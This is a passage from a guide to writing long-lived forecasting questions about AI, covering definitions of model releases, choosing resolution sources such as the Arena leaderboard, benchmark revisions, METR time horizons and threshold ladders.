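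Tier names can also fail in a multi-year question. "Mythos-class" is a marketing term that Anthropic could apply to a weaker model or stop using. It worked well in a market that lasted a day, but a question with a 2029 deadline would need a fallback definition.

Copying an old contract can also carry over mistakes. Solflare's Claude 5 contract is apparently Kalshi's, since its sentence on public release matches Kalshi's word for word. It ends with "Outcome verified from OpenAI", although OpenAI doesn't make Claude. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* has the same line, and ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) lists OpenAI's website as the source address for Kalshi's Mythos contract. Most likely, someone reused a template from a contract on GPT models.

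Resolvers could probably resolve the question correctly despite this mistake, but it also affected who may trade. The contracts bar employees of the "Source Agencies" from trading. Read literally, this rule excludes OpenAI's staff but not Anthropic's, who are most likely to know the launch date. Only a separate ban on trading with inside information covers Anthropic's staff.

### What counts as a release

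The rules on these platforms also disagree about who must be able to use a model. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* has the loosest definition:

| Who can use the model | Polymarket's GPT-5 rule | Kalshi's Mythos rule | Manifold's Fable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in an open beta (a public trial version) | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Anyone who joins an open waiting list | Counts | Not covered | Not covered |
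| Anyone who buys an expensive subscription | Not covered | Counts | Probably counts |
| Developers only, through an API (a connection for other software) | Not covered | Not covered | Counts |
| Partners whom the company has approved | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear |
| People in one country only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

**Betas and waiting lists.** An open beta is a release in most respects, because anyone can try the product, and companies sometimes keep the beta label for years. Waiting lists are more doubtful. Polymarket counts "open rolling waitlist signups" as a release, which apparently means a list that anyone can join and from which the company admits people over time. It doesn't specify whether the release happens when the list opens or when the first people get in. If a company opens a list two days before the deadline and admits nobody for a month,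 the question could defensibly resolve yes or no.

**Paid tiers.** Kalshi's rule accepts "a high-cost subscription tier". This is worth stating because someone could otherwise argue that a model costing hundreds of dollars a month isn't available to the general public. A published price is a good place to draw the line, since a company can turn customers away if they have to negotiate a contract.

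**Private access.** Mythos 5.1 was available to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organizations. Hari points out that Kalshi's exception is for plans the public can buy, which excludes a vetting program. In practice, access is private if the company chooses its customers individually. Manifold's rule could fail here because it also counts a model listed in the catalog of a major cloud provider such as Amazon. A company could list a model there and still approve each customer by hand.

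**Region.** None of the three rules specifies where the model must be available. Companies sometimes launch in only some countries at first, as OpenAI did in December 2024 when it released its video generator Sora without the European Union or the United Kingdom. Polymarket addressed location only after the US government's directive of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to suspend both new models. Under the rules of *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, as copied by Polymarket Explorer, access counts as restored even if Anthropic excludes customers by nationality. A companion market on Mythos 5, also copied by Polymarket Explorer, requires only one US partner to regain access. That is reasonable for a product that was never public, but it would be a very weak test of a public launch. A question writer should normally name the country where the forecast's users live.

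Polymarket's GPT-5 rule required OpenAI to announce publicly that the model was available. The Mythos rules added that a working model labeled with its version name on the company's website counts as announced, but placeholder text and labeling errors don't. These exclusions matter because model names often appear before people can use the models. For example, people found "claude-fable-5" in online listings of models before Fable 5 launched.

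**Restricted functions.** These rules all treat a model as either available or not, but Fable 5 was available for most tasks and passed some requests to an older model. If a question matters because of a particular function, its definition of release should require that function to be available in the new model.

### A model clause, and four invented releases

Suppose an invented company, Tamarack, sells an AI model called Tamarack 4, and a question writer wants to know whether it will release a successor by the end of 2029. The criteria could say:

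1. Period: The release must happen between January 1, 2027 and 11:59 p.m. UTC on December 31, 2029.
2. Name: A model counts if its official name includes "Tamarack" and a version number of 5 or higher. Smaller and cheaper versions count.
3. Successor: A model with another name counts if Tamarack states in writing that it replaces Tamarack 4 or belongs to a later generation.
4. Shared models: If Tamarack confirms that it offers one underlying model under several names, and one of them meets rule 2 or 3, they all do. Added safeguards make no difference.
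5. Exclusion: A model numbered 4.1, 4.5 or any other 4-point version never counts, even if it meets another rule.
6. Release: Any adult in the United States must be able to use the model through an app, a website or an API, free or at a published price. Access that requires individual approval or a place on a waiting list doesn't count.

Rule 3 relies on the company's own words, so a resolver can check it without judging how large a step the new model is. But it gives Tamarack some control over the answer, and a company might call a minor update a new generation to attract attention. Rule 5 limits this for numbered updates. For a real-money market, the writer might also want independent news outlets to agree.

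The next step is to invent some awkward releases and check whether the answers are acceptable. Of the other two columns in this table, one uses the successor clause and release definition from Polymarket's GPT-5 rule, and the other uses Kalshi's simple wording, "a model called Tamarack 5".

| Invented release | Model clause | Polymarket's wording | Kalshi's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March 2028, Tamarack launches "Juniper" at $300 a month and calls it the generation after Tamarack 4 | Yes | Probably Yes | No |
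| In June 2028, approved banks get "Tamarack 5", and the public gets the same model with safeguards as "Cedar" | Yes | Probably Yes | No |
| On December 28, 2029, Tamarack opens a waiting list for Tamarack 5 and admits the first people in January | No | Probably Yes | Unclear |
| From 2027, Tamarack drops version numbers and improves a model called "Tamarack" every month, without announcing a new generation | No | Unclear | No |

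Juniper qualifies under rule 3 whatever it costs, because its price is published. Cedar would be hard to judge without rule 4, because Tamarack might never describe it as a successor to anything. Rule 6 has to be explicit because of cases like the waiting list, where a few days at the end of a three-year question could otherwise decide the answer.

The fourth case is the most worrying. By 2029 the model might be far better than Tamarack 4, and the question would still resolve No because the company never announced a new generation. Adding more wording about successors won't help much, since there may be no single update large enough to count as one. If the writer cares about Tamarack's release schedule, No is a fair answer, and the fine print should mention this case so that forecasters can allow for it. If the writer cares about what customers can do with the product, the question should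 define it by function, such as by how many secret test cases Tamarack's best public model gets right on a fixed date.

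## Choosing a source that will still settle the question years later

The source chosen to settle a question about a product can close, move or start calculating its figures differently, even if the product survives. How much this matters depends on whether the forecast is about the world or about the source.

### The true answer, or what a source will publish

When a question names a source, Metaculus asks its moderators to check whether the question is about the source itself or about what the source measures. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the organization's behavior, so no other source will do. A question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the climate, and it names NASA only because NASA measures temperature well. Unless the writer stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes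 that a question is about the true answer.

By default, if Metaculus administrators judge a question's source to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent. The question writer can prevent this by stating that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source is gone, or that it tracks one publisher "regardless of publications by other sources".

Replacing NASA would be easy because several agencies measure global temperature. AI sources rarely have such close substitutes, and two leaderboards can easily have different winners. Administrators can also drop a source as "inadequate" if it still publishes but they no longer trust it. If the source only changes its method, they may annul the question, because Metaculus lists a stable methodology among the unstated assumptions that can fail. A question that only names a leaderboard could therefore resolve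 on the new figures, resolve on another leaderboard's figures, or be annulled. The question writer should choose one of these outcomes in advance.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Polymarket's markets on the best AI model show how much wording it can take to specify a source that will last. They have run since at least January 2025, when Mousterou (2025) described one, and they all rely on the same leaderboard. LMSYS, a research collective, started it as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Although the markets' titles refer to the best model, their rules settle them only by which model Arena ranks first.

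Arena's *FAQ* explains that its scores come from visitors who type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, Bradley-Terry, turns these votes into a score for each model, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On Arena's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings in chess, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

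The leads at the top are much smaller than that. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527.5 on October 28, 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, which had been first six days earlier, at 1517.2. A ten-point lead means Carbon would win about 51% of its contests with Argon. A market on the "best" model can therefore depend on a difference that few users would notice.

People also tend to vote for long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS added a setting called style control, described in its *Does style matter?* (2024). The setting estimates how much votes depend on an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists, and separates that effect from the model's score. Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th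 to 10th.

The two settings measure different things and neither gives the true ranking, so a question writer has to choose one. LMSYS pointed out that a model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better, in which case the correction could discount some real quality.

### How Polymarket's rules grew

Polymarket's rules changed several times in 2025 and 2026:

| Market | What decides it | Style control | If two are level |
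|---|---|---|---|
| Number one at some point in 2025 | Score | Off | A tie for first is enough |
| End of October 2025 | Score | Off | Alphabetical by company |
| End of December 2025 | Score | On | Alphabetical by company |
| April 17, 2026 | Score | Off | Alphabetical by model |
| May 8, 2026 | Rank | Off | Score |
| End of 2026 | Rank | Off | Unrounded score, then alphabetical by company |

The rules mention style control because LMSYS created the setting. The site Accrue has many copies of Polymarket's rules. One of them, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, required style control to be off. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, Polymarket also had a market with it on by September 2025, probably because Arena's default had changed and people who opened the leaderboard no longer saw the table that the older markets used. Accrue's *Which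 company has top AI model end of December?* calls style control the default.

Specifying a leaderboard's "default" view is convenient in a multi-year question, but the default can change. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on August 26, 2025, the company made scores not corrected for style the default on its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. An author who wants Arena's best estimate at the time of resolution should specify the default view. To get figures comparable with today's, the author should name the setting instead, though Arena may remove it.

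Alphabetical order was already the tiebreaker in January 2025. It is arbitrary but prevents disputes, provided that the rules specify which name to use for each company. If a market listed Google as "Alphabet", Google would beat Anthropic in a tie rather than lose. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* therefore uses each name as it appears in the market.

**Score or rank.** Until November 2025, leaderboard ranks were a poor basis for a market because many models tied. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose margins of error lay entirely above its own. Carbon's margin ran from 1518.1 to 1536.9 and Argon's from 1510.6 to 1523.8. These overlap, so both models would have ranked first under that rule. In July 2025, LMArena also gave more weight to models with few votes and the margins widened, which made ties more common.

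On November 14, 2025, LMArena began giving each model its own rank, based only on its score, and moved the uncertainty into a separate column. Polymarket's weekly markets switched from scores to ranks almost six months later. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* still uses the score, while its *Best AI model on May 8?* uses the rank. The new ranks made the switch practical, but Polymarket may have switched for another reason.

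The change matters when two scores look the same after rounding. Suppose Google's model has 1500.4 points and Anthropic's has 1499.6, so the leaderboard shows 1500 for both. Under the older rule, a resolver could call this a tie and pick Anthropic because it comes first alphabetically. Google wins under the newer rule, which Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives in full.

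The same market seems to have had both versions in June 2026. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* has the older wording for one company's part of the market, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* has the newer tiebreaker for the whole group. A close finish could have left traders arguing about which text applied.

Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos*, a market on the first coding score of a Claude Mythos model counts only the displayed score, whatever the underlying data show. This is safer for a question that has to last, because anyone can check and save a displayed number. The underlying data can also be out of date. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti noticed that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from Arena's published dataset. Someone at Arena had to add it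 by hand.

### What can change at a source that stays open

Arena's address has changed twice in less than a year and a half. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the leaderboard's move to lmarena.ai in September 2024, and Arena took its current name and moved to arena.ai in January 2026. Polymarket's market for the end of 2026 still gives the old address. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has the best Math AI model end of June?* gives the new address for the table and the old one for the source. This is harmless as long as the old address redirects to the new site, but a writer should also name the publisher and the table in case the redirect stops working.

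The data behind the scores also change while markets are open. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on May 12, 2026, Arena began counting votes from a different part of its site, where people compare answers mid-conversation. Arena also planned to add such votes from previous months and warned that scores might shift slightly. These conversations had longer and harder prompts, so both the number of votes and the mix of tasks changed. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. A question about the score "on June 30" needs to specify whether it means the score shown that day or one Arena calculated later.

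Even a model's name on the leaderboard can change. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's grok-imagine-image and gave the plain name to the latest version. A question written in February about the score of "grok-imagine-image" would have referred to a different model by April. Question writers can avoid this problem by recording the version or release date of any model they use for comparison.

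### If the site is down or gone

If the leaderboard site is down at the appointed time, most of Polymarket's Arena markets stay open and resolve on the first check after it returns. That is reasonable for an hour's outage, but if the site were down from December 31 to January 4, a model that joined the leaderboard on January 3 could win a market about the end of December. A copy of the leaderboard saved on December 30 would usually be better evidence.

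Similar markets can have different rules for what happens if their source closes permanently. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* would resolve using "another credible source". Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, which is also about reaching a given score in 2026, would resolve No.

Resolving No is clear, but it makes the forecast depend partly on whether the website survives, much as Kalshi's Mythos contract depended partly on the model's name. A 30% chance that Arena closes first would lower a 60% forecast to 42%. Switching to another source avoids that problem but is hard to do here, since a score of 1550 on Arena means nothing on another leaderboard. It works better for a market about which company ranks first, because any leaderboard has a first place. For a score threshold, cancelling the question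 without scoring it is the most honest choice.

### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked AI papers to their code and listed the best published results on each benchmark. It launched in 2018 and became a standard place to look up records, which made it a natural source for forecasting questions about them. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* reports that Meta closed the site around July 24 or 25 of that year. The live tables and API are no longer maintained, although an archive of the old data survives on GitHub.

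Suppose that someone had asked in 2023 what the top score in one of its tables would be on December 31, 2025. The source would have vanished five months before the question was due, and the resolver would have had four imperfect choices:

- Hugging Face, the AI platform to which the old address sent visitors, offers a feed of new papers, which doesn't show who holds a record.
- CodeSOTA keeps tables of records, but it is a rival site promoting itself as a replacement and may have different standards for what it lists.
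- The archive on GitHub has the original tables but would miss any record set after the closure.
- The papers themselves are still available, but searching them all for the best result could take hours.

The papers are still the best fallback, because Papers with Code only collected results that other people had published. A better question would have asked for the highest score in any public paper, with the website as a convenient first place to look. The answer would then not depend on the website, so the resolver could still find it after the site closed, though it would take longer. Arena, by contrast, produces its own scores, so nobody could look them up elsewhere if it closed.

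### Revised benchmarks and indexes

A source can also change what it measures while keeping its name. In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One of its measures, Bash Recovery, tracked how many turns a model needed to recover after a failed command. In October, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command. A model that made many mistakes but corrected them quickly could do well on the old measure and badly on the new one. Arena acknowledged that many models' results had shifted.

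A benchmark can have two successors. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the Text Arena coding leaderboard as the former WebDev Arena, where people judged websites built by AI. But according to Arena's changelog, Arena moved the WebDev leaderboard to Code Arena in November 2025 and has kept adding models to it there. Someone resolving an old question about WebDev Arena could therefore check either leaderboard, and a model might lead only one of them.

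Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, also has more than one version. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the test, have issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Claude Opus 5.5 68% on HLE-Diamond. Because the models differ, these scores don't show which version is harder. But if a question asks only whether an AI will pass 70% "on Humanity's Last Exam", the answer could depend on which version the resolver uses.

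Indexes are more prone to this problem because they combine several tests into one number, and the publisher can change the mix. Artificial Analysis, for example, published its score for Opus 5.5 when it announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Suppose an index averages five tests, and the best model scores 90 on each. If the publisher replaces two of them with harder tests on which the model scores 40, its overall score falls from 90 to 70, although the model hasn't changed. A question on whether any model will reach 95 would then be much less likely to resolve yes.

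A question writer can keep the meaning constant by fixing the version, for example "HLE-Diamond, using the questions available on January 1, 2027". Companies may stop reporting results on an old test, though, so the criteria should specify whether the resolver may run it. The writer can instead use the publisher's newest version. This suits questions about which company is first, because companies can still be ranked on a new scale. It suits a fixed threshold only if the criteria include a way to convert the threshold to the new scale.

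A reference model can be used to convert a threshold from one version of a benchmark to another. The question could ask whether any system will make half as many errors as Claude Opus 5.5 on the version in use when the question resolves. If Opus 5.5 scores 68%, the threshold is 84%; if a harder version cuts that score to 50%, the threshold becomes 75%. The conversion is approximate, since halving the errors may be harder on one version than on the other, and someone has to test Opus 5.5 on the new version. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, needs the same care.

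### Which kinds of source last

A source for a three-year question has to survive, and it should have no stake in the answer. The common kinds compare roughly as follows:

| Kind of source | Likely life | Independence from AI companies | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Until publishing stops suiting the company | None | The company drops or redefines a figure |
| Official statistics | Often decades | High | Slow publication and outdated categories |
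| Academic benchmarks | The questions last, but interest fades | Mixed, since companies often run the tests | Nobody tests the newest models |
| Commercial leaderboards | As long as the business does | Mixed, since ranked companies may be customers | Frequent changes of method |
| Surveys | Years, if they belong to a regular series | Usually high | New wording or new answer choices |

Company statements are the best evidence of a company's own actions, such as a price or a launch date. They are much weaker evidence for figures that investors watch, because the company can choose which number to publish. Official statistics are the safest choice for questions about slow changes in jobs or business use of AI, but even an official series can stop, as one did during the government shutdown that spoiled a question in the study by Bosse and colleagues. A regular survey is often the best source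 on how many people use AI, if the question's criteria quote the survey's wording.

Commercial leaderboards are the hardest to judge. Arena has the money to continue. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $150 million in January of that year, and Arena later announced annualized revenue of $100 million. But it earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including those it ranks. It promised to stay neutral when it became a company. That promise may well be sincere, but keeping it depends on the company's own restraint.

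*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond incentives. It says that companies ran undisclosed private tests on Arena and could choose to publish only the best results, and that makers of proprietary models had more access to data than makers of open ones. It also found that Arena had retired many models without telling their makers, which made the rankings less reliable.

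Selective reporting can raise a score even if nobody improves a model. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 5 points up or down. The highest-scoring version will on average appear nearly 8 points better than it is. That is most of the gap between Carbon and Argon. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. The label helps, and a careful question would exclude preliminary scores.

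These objections matter most when a question is meant to find out which model is actually better. Someone deciding which model a hospital should buy needs a test of medical work, and should treat Arena's ranking as weak evidence. Arena is still a suitable source, despite its faults, for a question about which company will be able to advertise first place on it.

### An ordered fallback clause

For a question with a 2029 deadline, a phrase such as "another credible source" leaves too much to the resolver. The author should list the sources in order and state what moves the resolver from one to the next. Suppose the question is whether Google will have the top model on Arena's text leaderboard on December 1, 2029. The criteria could say:

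1. Main source: The resolver checks the overall table of Arena's text leaderboard, in its default view, at noon UTC on December 1, 2029. A change in Arena's name, owner or web address makes no difference.
2. Figure: The model with the highest displayed score is first. A tie for first counts as Yes. Models with preliminary scores don't count.
3. Change of method: The resolver accepts Arena's new method if its scores still come from people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise the resolver treats the leaderboard as closed and goes to rule 5.
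4. Outage: If the table is unavailable, the resolver uses the latest saved copy from the previous seven days. If there is none, the resolver uses the first version to appear in the next seven days.
5. Closure: If rule 4 produces no table, the resolver uses the public leaderboard that meets the condition in rule 3 and reports the most votes for November 2029.
6. Last resort: If no such leaderboard reports at least 100,000 votes for that month, the question resolves as Ambiguous.

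Under rule 3, forecasters are predicting the judgment of ordinary users, which Arena happens to measure, and rule 5 follows from that. If they were predicting Arena's own ranking, rule 5 would have to go, and the question would go straight to Ambiguous if Arena closed. The minimum in rule 6 prevents a tiny website from deciding the question. The exact number matters less than having one, but the author should check that it is well below what Arena collects now.

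Rule 4 works only if someone saves the copies, so the criteria also need an archiving instruction:

> On the opening date, on the first day of each quarter and on each of the last seven days before the deadline, the resolver will save the leaderboard as an image, download the data behind it, and save Arena's explanation of its method. The resolver will post links to all three under the question.

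The image is needed because public web archives sometimes save an interactive page without the table inside it. The data file should have a version number, like the ones LLM Reference records with its Arena scores, so that people can later tell which release the resolver used. Saving the code that calculates the scores also helps. LMArena made the current code public in *Arena-Rank* after it had stopped maintaining an earlier public version. The code alone can't reproduce the official scores, though, because Arena releases only part of its voting data. If the leaderboard closes, the saved tables may be the only complete record of what it showed.

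## Setting ranges, thresholds and dates when progress is fast

Even if its resolution source lasts, a question can become useless because AI systems pass its threshold soon after it opens. Writers tend to set the threshold by adding a margin that looks generous to today's best result. AI systems have often passed such thresholds in less than a year.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

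FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, and forecast that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the actual scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

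Todd's review covers several other forecasts. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting world events.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
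| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Some forecasts were accurate or may prove too high. Todd expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may be too much. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Test scores have moved much faster than the economy, so a writer shouldn't use the same margin for both.

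Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the nearer-term AI forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risks. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

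One-year forecasts have sometimes been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that scores were growing exponentially, which makes a rise from 2% to 4% as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

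That pattern has to stop as a score approaches 100%, and it is then better to base thresholds on the number of errors. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, as does going from 95% to 97.5%, so those scores make better thresholds than evenly spaced ones. Once the best score is 94%, though, a new question probably needs a harder test.

### METR's time horizon, three years ahead

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no maximum score, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI system is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is calculated. METR times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates the time where it has no good measurement, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's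 success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on every task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

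Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. For a question written that month about the horizon in November 2029, three years at that rate would mean ten doublings, to 27 × 2¹⁰, or about 27,600 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is nearly 14 years of one person's work.

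METR's earlier estimate, based on models from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. That gives 27 × 2^(36/7), or about 950 hours, less than half a year's work. The unrounded figure in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 196 days or nearly six and a half months, raises the result to about 1,300 hours.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold each year. At that rate, thresholds that look absurdly high don't last long:

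| Threshold | Date passed if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date passed if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 1,000 hours | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 10,000 hours | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| 100,000 hours | June 2030 | October 2033 |

A threshold of 1,000 hours is 37 times the current record, yet models would pass it by the end of 2029 on either trend.

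### Choosing the range

For numeric questions, Metaculus recommends a range that covers most possible outcomes but is no wider than necessary. A linear scale makes this hard when plausible answers differ by a factor of 29. On a scale from 0 to 100,000 hours, 950 hours is within the first 1%, and forecasters could barely mark the difference between 300 and 900 hours.

A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold increase the same width. If the scale runs from 10 to 100,000 hours, 950 hours is near the middle and 27,600 hours is 86% of the way along.

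Metaculus also recommends open bounds, which let forecasters assign probability to values outside the range, if there is even a small chance of such a value. Such values are possible here. METR's January 2026 analysis found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Continuing the 89-day trend from 27 hours would give about 137,000 hours by November 2029.

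The lower bound should be open too, because METR sometimes revises old results, which could lower the latest record even if no model got worse. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in that easier range may reflect the tasks rather than the models.

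The level of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date of passing a threshold by about four months, which matters much less over three years than whether the pace holds.

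Writers can also overcorrect after a surprise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to the January forecast. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it favors setting a wide range over raising the range after every impressive release.

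### Whether anyone can measure the answer

A question's range can include 27,600 hours even if no test can measure a value that high. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

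METR has added longer tasks and could add more, but it can't wait 14 years for someone to finish one. Cotra also doubts that time horizons work as a measure for very long tasks. Several people can split up a month-long project but not a small bug fix, so AI agents that can do each part and coordinate well enough may be able to complete projects of any length. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so few tasks may qualify at the top of the range.

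The criteria should therefore cover the case where METR reports only a minimum, such as "more than 500 hours". A yes-or-no question with a threshold of 300 hours could still resolve Yes, but a question asking for the exact number could not be resolved unless the writer had included a rule for minimums.

Even a well-measured horizon may not be what the reader needs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. The METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that real work is much messier than test tasks. AI may pass 160 hours on METR's tasks long before it can take over month-long projects, so a manager who wants to know when it can do so should ask about such projects directly.

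### How much one threshold can reveal

The answer to a yes-or-no question with forecast probability p gives an expected −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. A question with a 50% forecast gives 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, while one with a 97% forecast gives about 0.19 bits. Five unrelated questions with 97% forecasts therefore give about as much expected information as one with a 50% forecast.

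A 97% forecast can still be useful, for example to a hospital that would face a disaster in the other 3% of cases. But readers learn little about how far AI will go from a threshold that nearly everyone expects it to pass or that nobody expects it to reach. The writer usually can't tell in advance which number will split opinion evenly, and even then the forecast may move toward 0% or 100% within months.

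### A ladder of thresholds

A writer can avoid relying on one number by asking the same question at several thresholds. Polymarket did this with a market on the highest score that any AI model would reach on Arena's text leaderboard by December 31, 2026. Accrue has the prices from mid-May, when the leading score was 1510 and the 1500 threshold had already been passed:

| Threshold | Price of Yes | Implied chance that the highest score is between this threshold and the next |
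|---|---|---|
| 1550 | 32% | 14% |
| 1600 | 18% | 7% |
| 1650 | 11% | 1% |
| 1700 | 10% | 10% (no higher threshold) |

The remaining 68% is the chance that no model reaches 1550. Subtracting neighboring prices turns the four yes-or-no forecasts into a rough forecast of the score. By the same measure, the four questions together provide about 1.4 bits of information, compared with 0.9 for the 1550 question alone and 0.5 for the 1700 question.

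A ladder also makes doubtful forecasts easier to spot. A model can never be more likely to reach a higher threshold than a lower one, and these prices are consistent with that. But they also imply that a model that reached 1650 would almost certainly reach 1700, which is hard to believe. Traders had exchanged only about $5,000 on the 1700 threshold, so its price is weak evidence.

The spacing between thresholds should suit how fast the measure moves. Arena scores rise slowly, because a model would have to beat May's leader in about 75% of comparisons to reach 1700 points. The top score in late October was 1527.5, only 17.5 points higher than in May, though the two figures may use different style settings. Thresholds of 1520, 1530 and 1540 would have been more useful than 1650 and 1700. METR's horizon grows so quickly that each threshold should be about three times the one before: 100, 300,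 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours. At the current pace, models would pass one of these roughly every six months.

### "At any time", "on" and "first"

Small differences in the wording of a date can reverse an answer. Suppose Larch, an invented coding assistant, first passes 50 million monthly users in June 2028, when it has 52 million. Its maker reports the figure on August 14. Larch then loses users to rivals and has 41 million in December 2029.

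| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Larch have at least 50 million monthly users in any month before January 1, 2030? | Yes |
| Will Larch have at least 50 million monthly users in December 2029? | No |
| In which month will Larch first have at least 50 million users? | June 2028 |
| On what date will Larch's maker first report at least 50 million monthly users? | August 14, 2028 |

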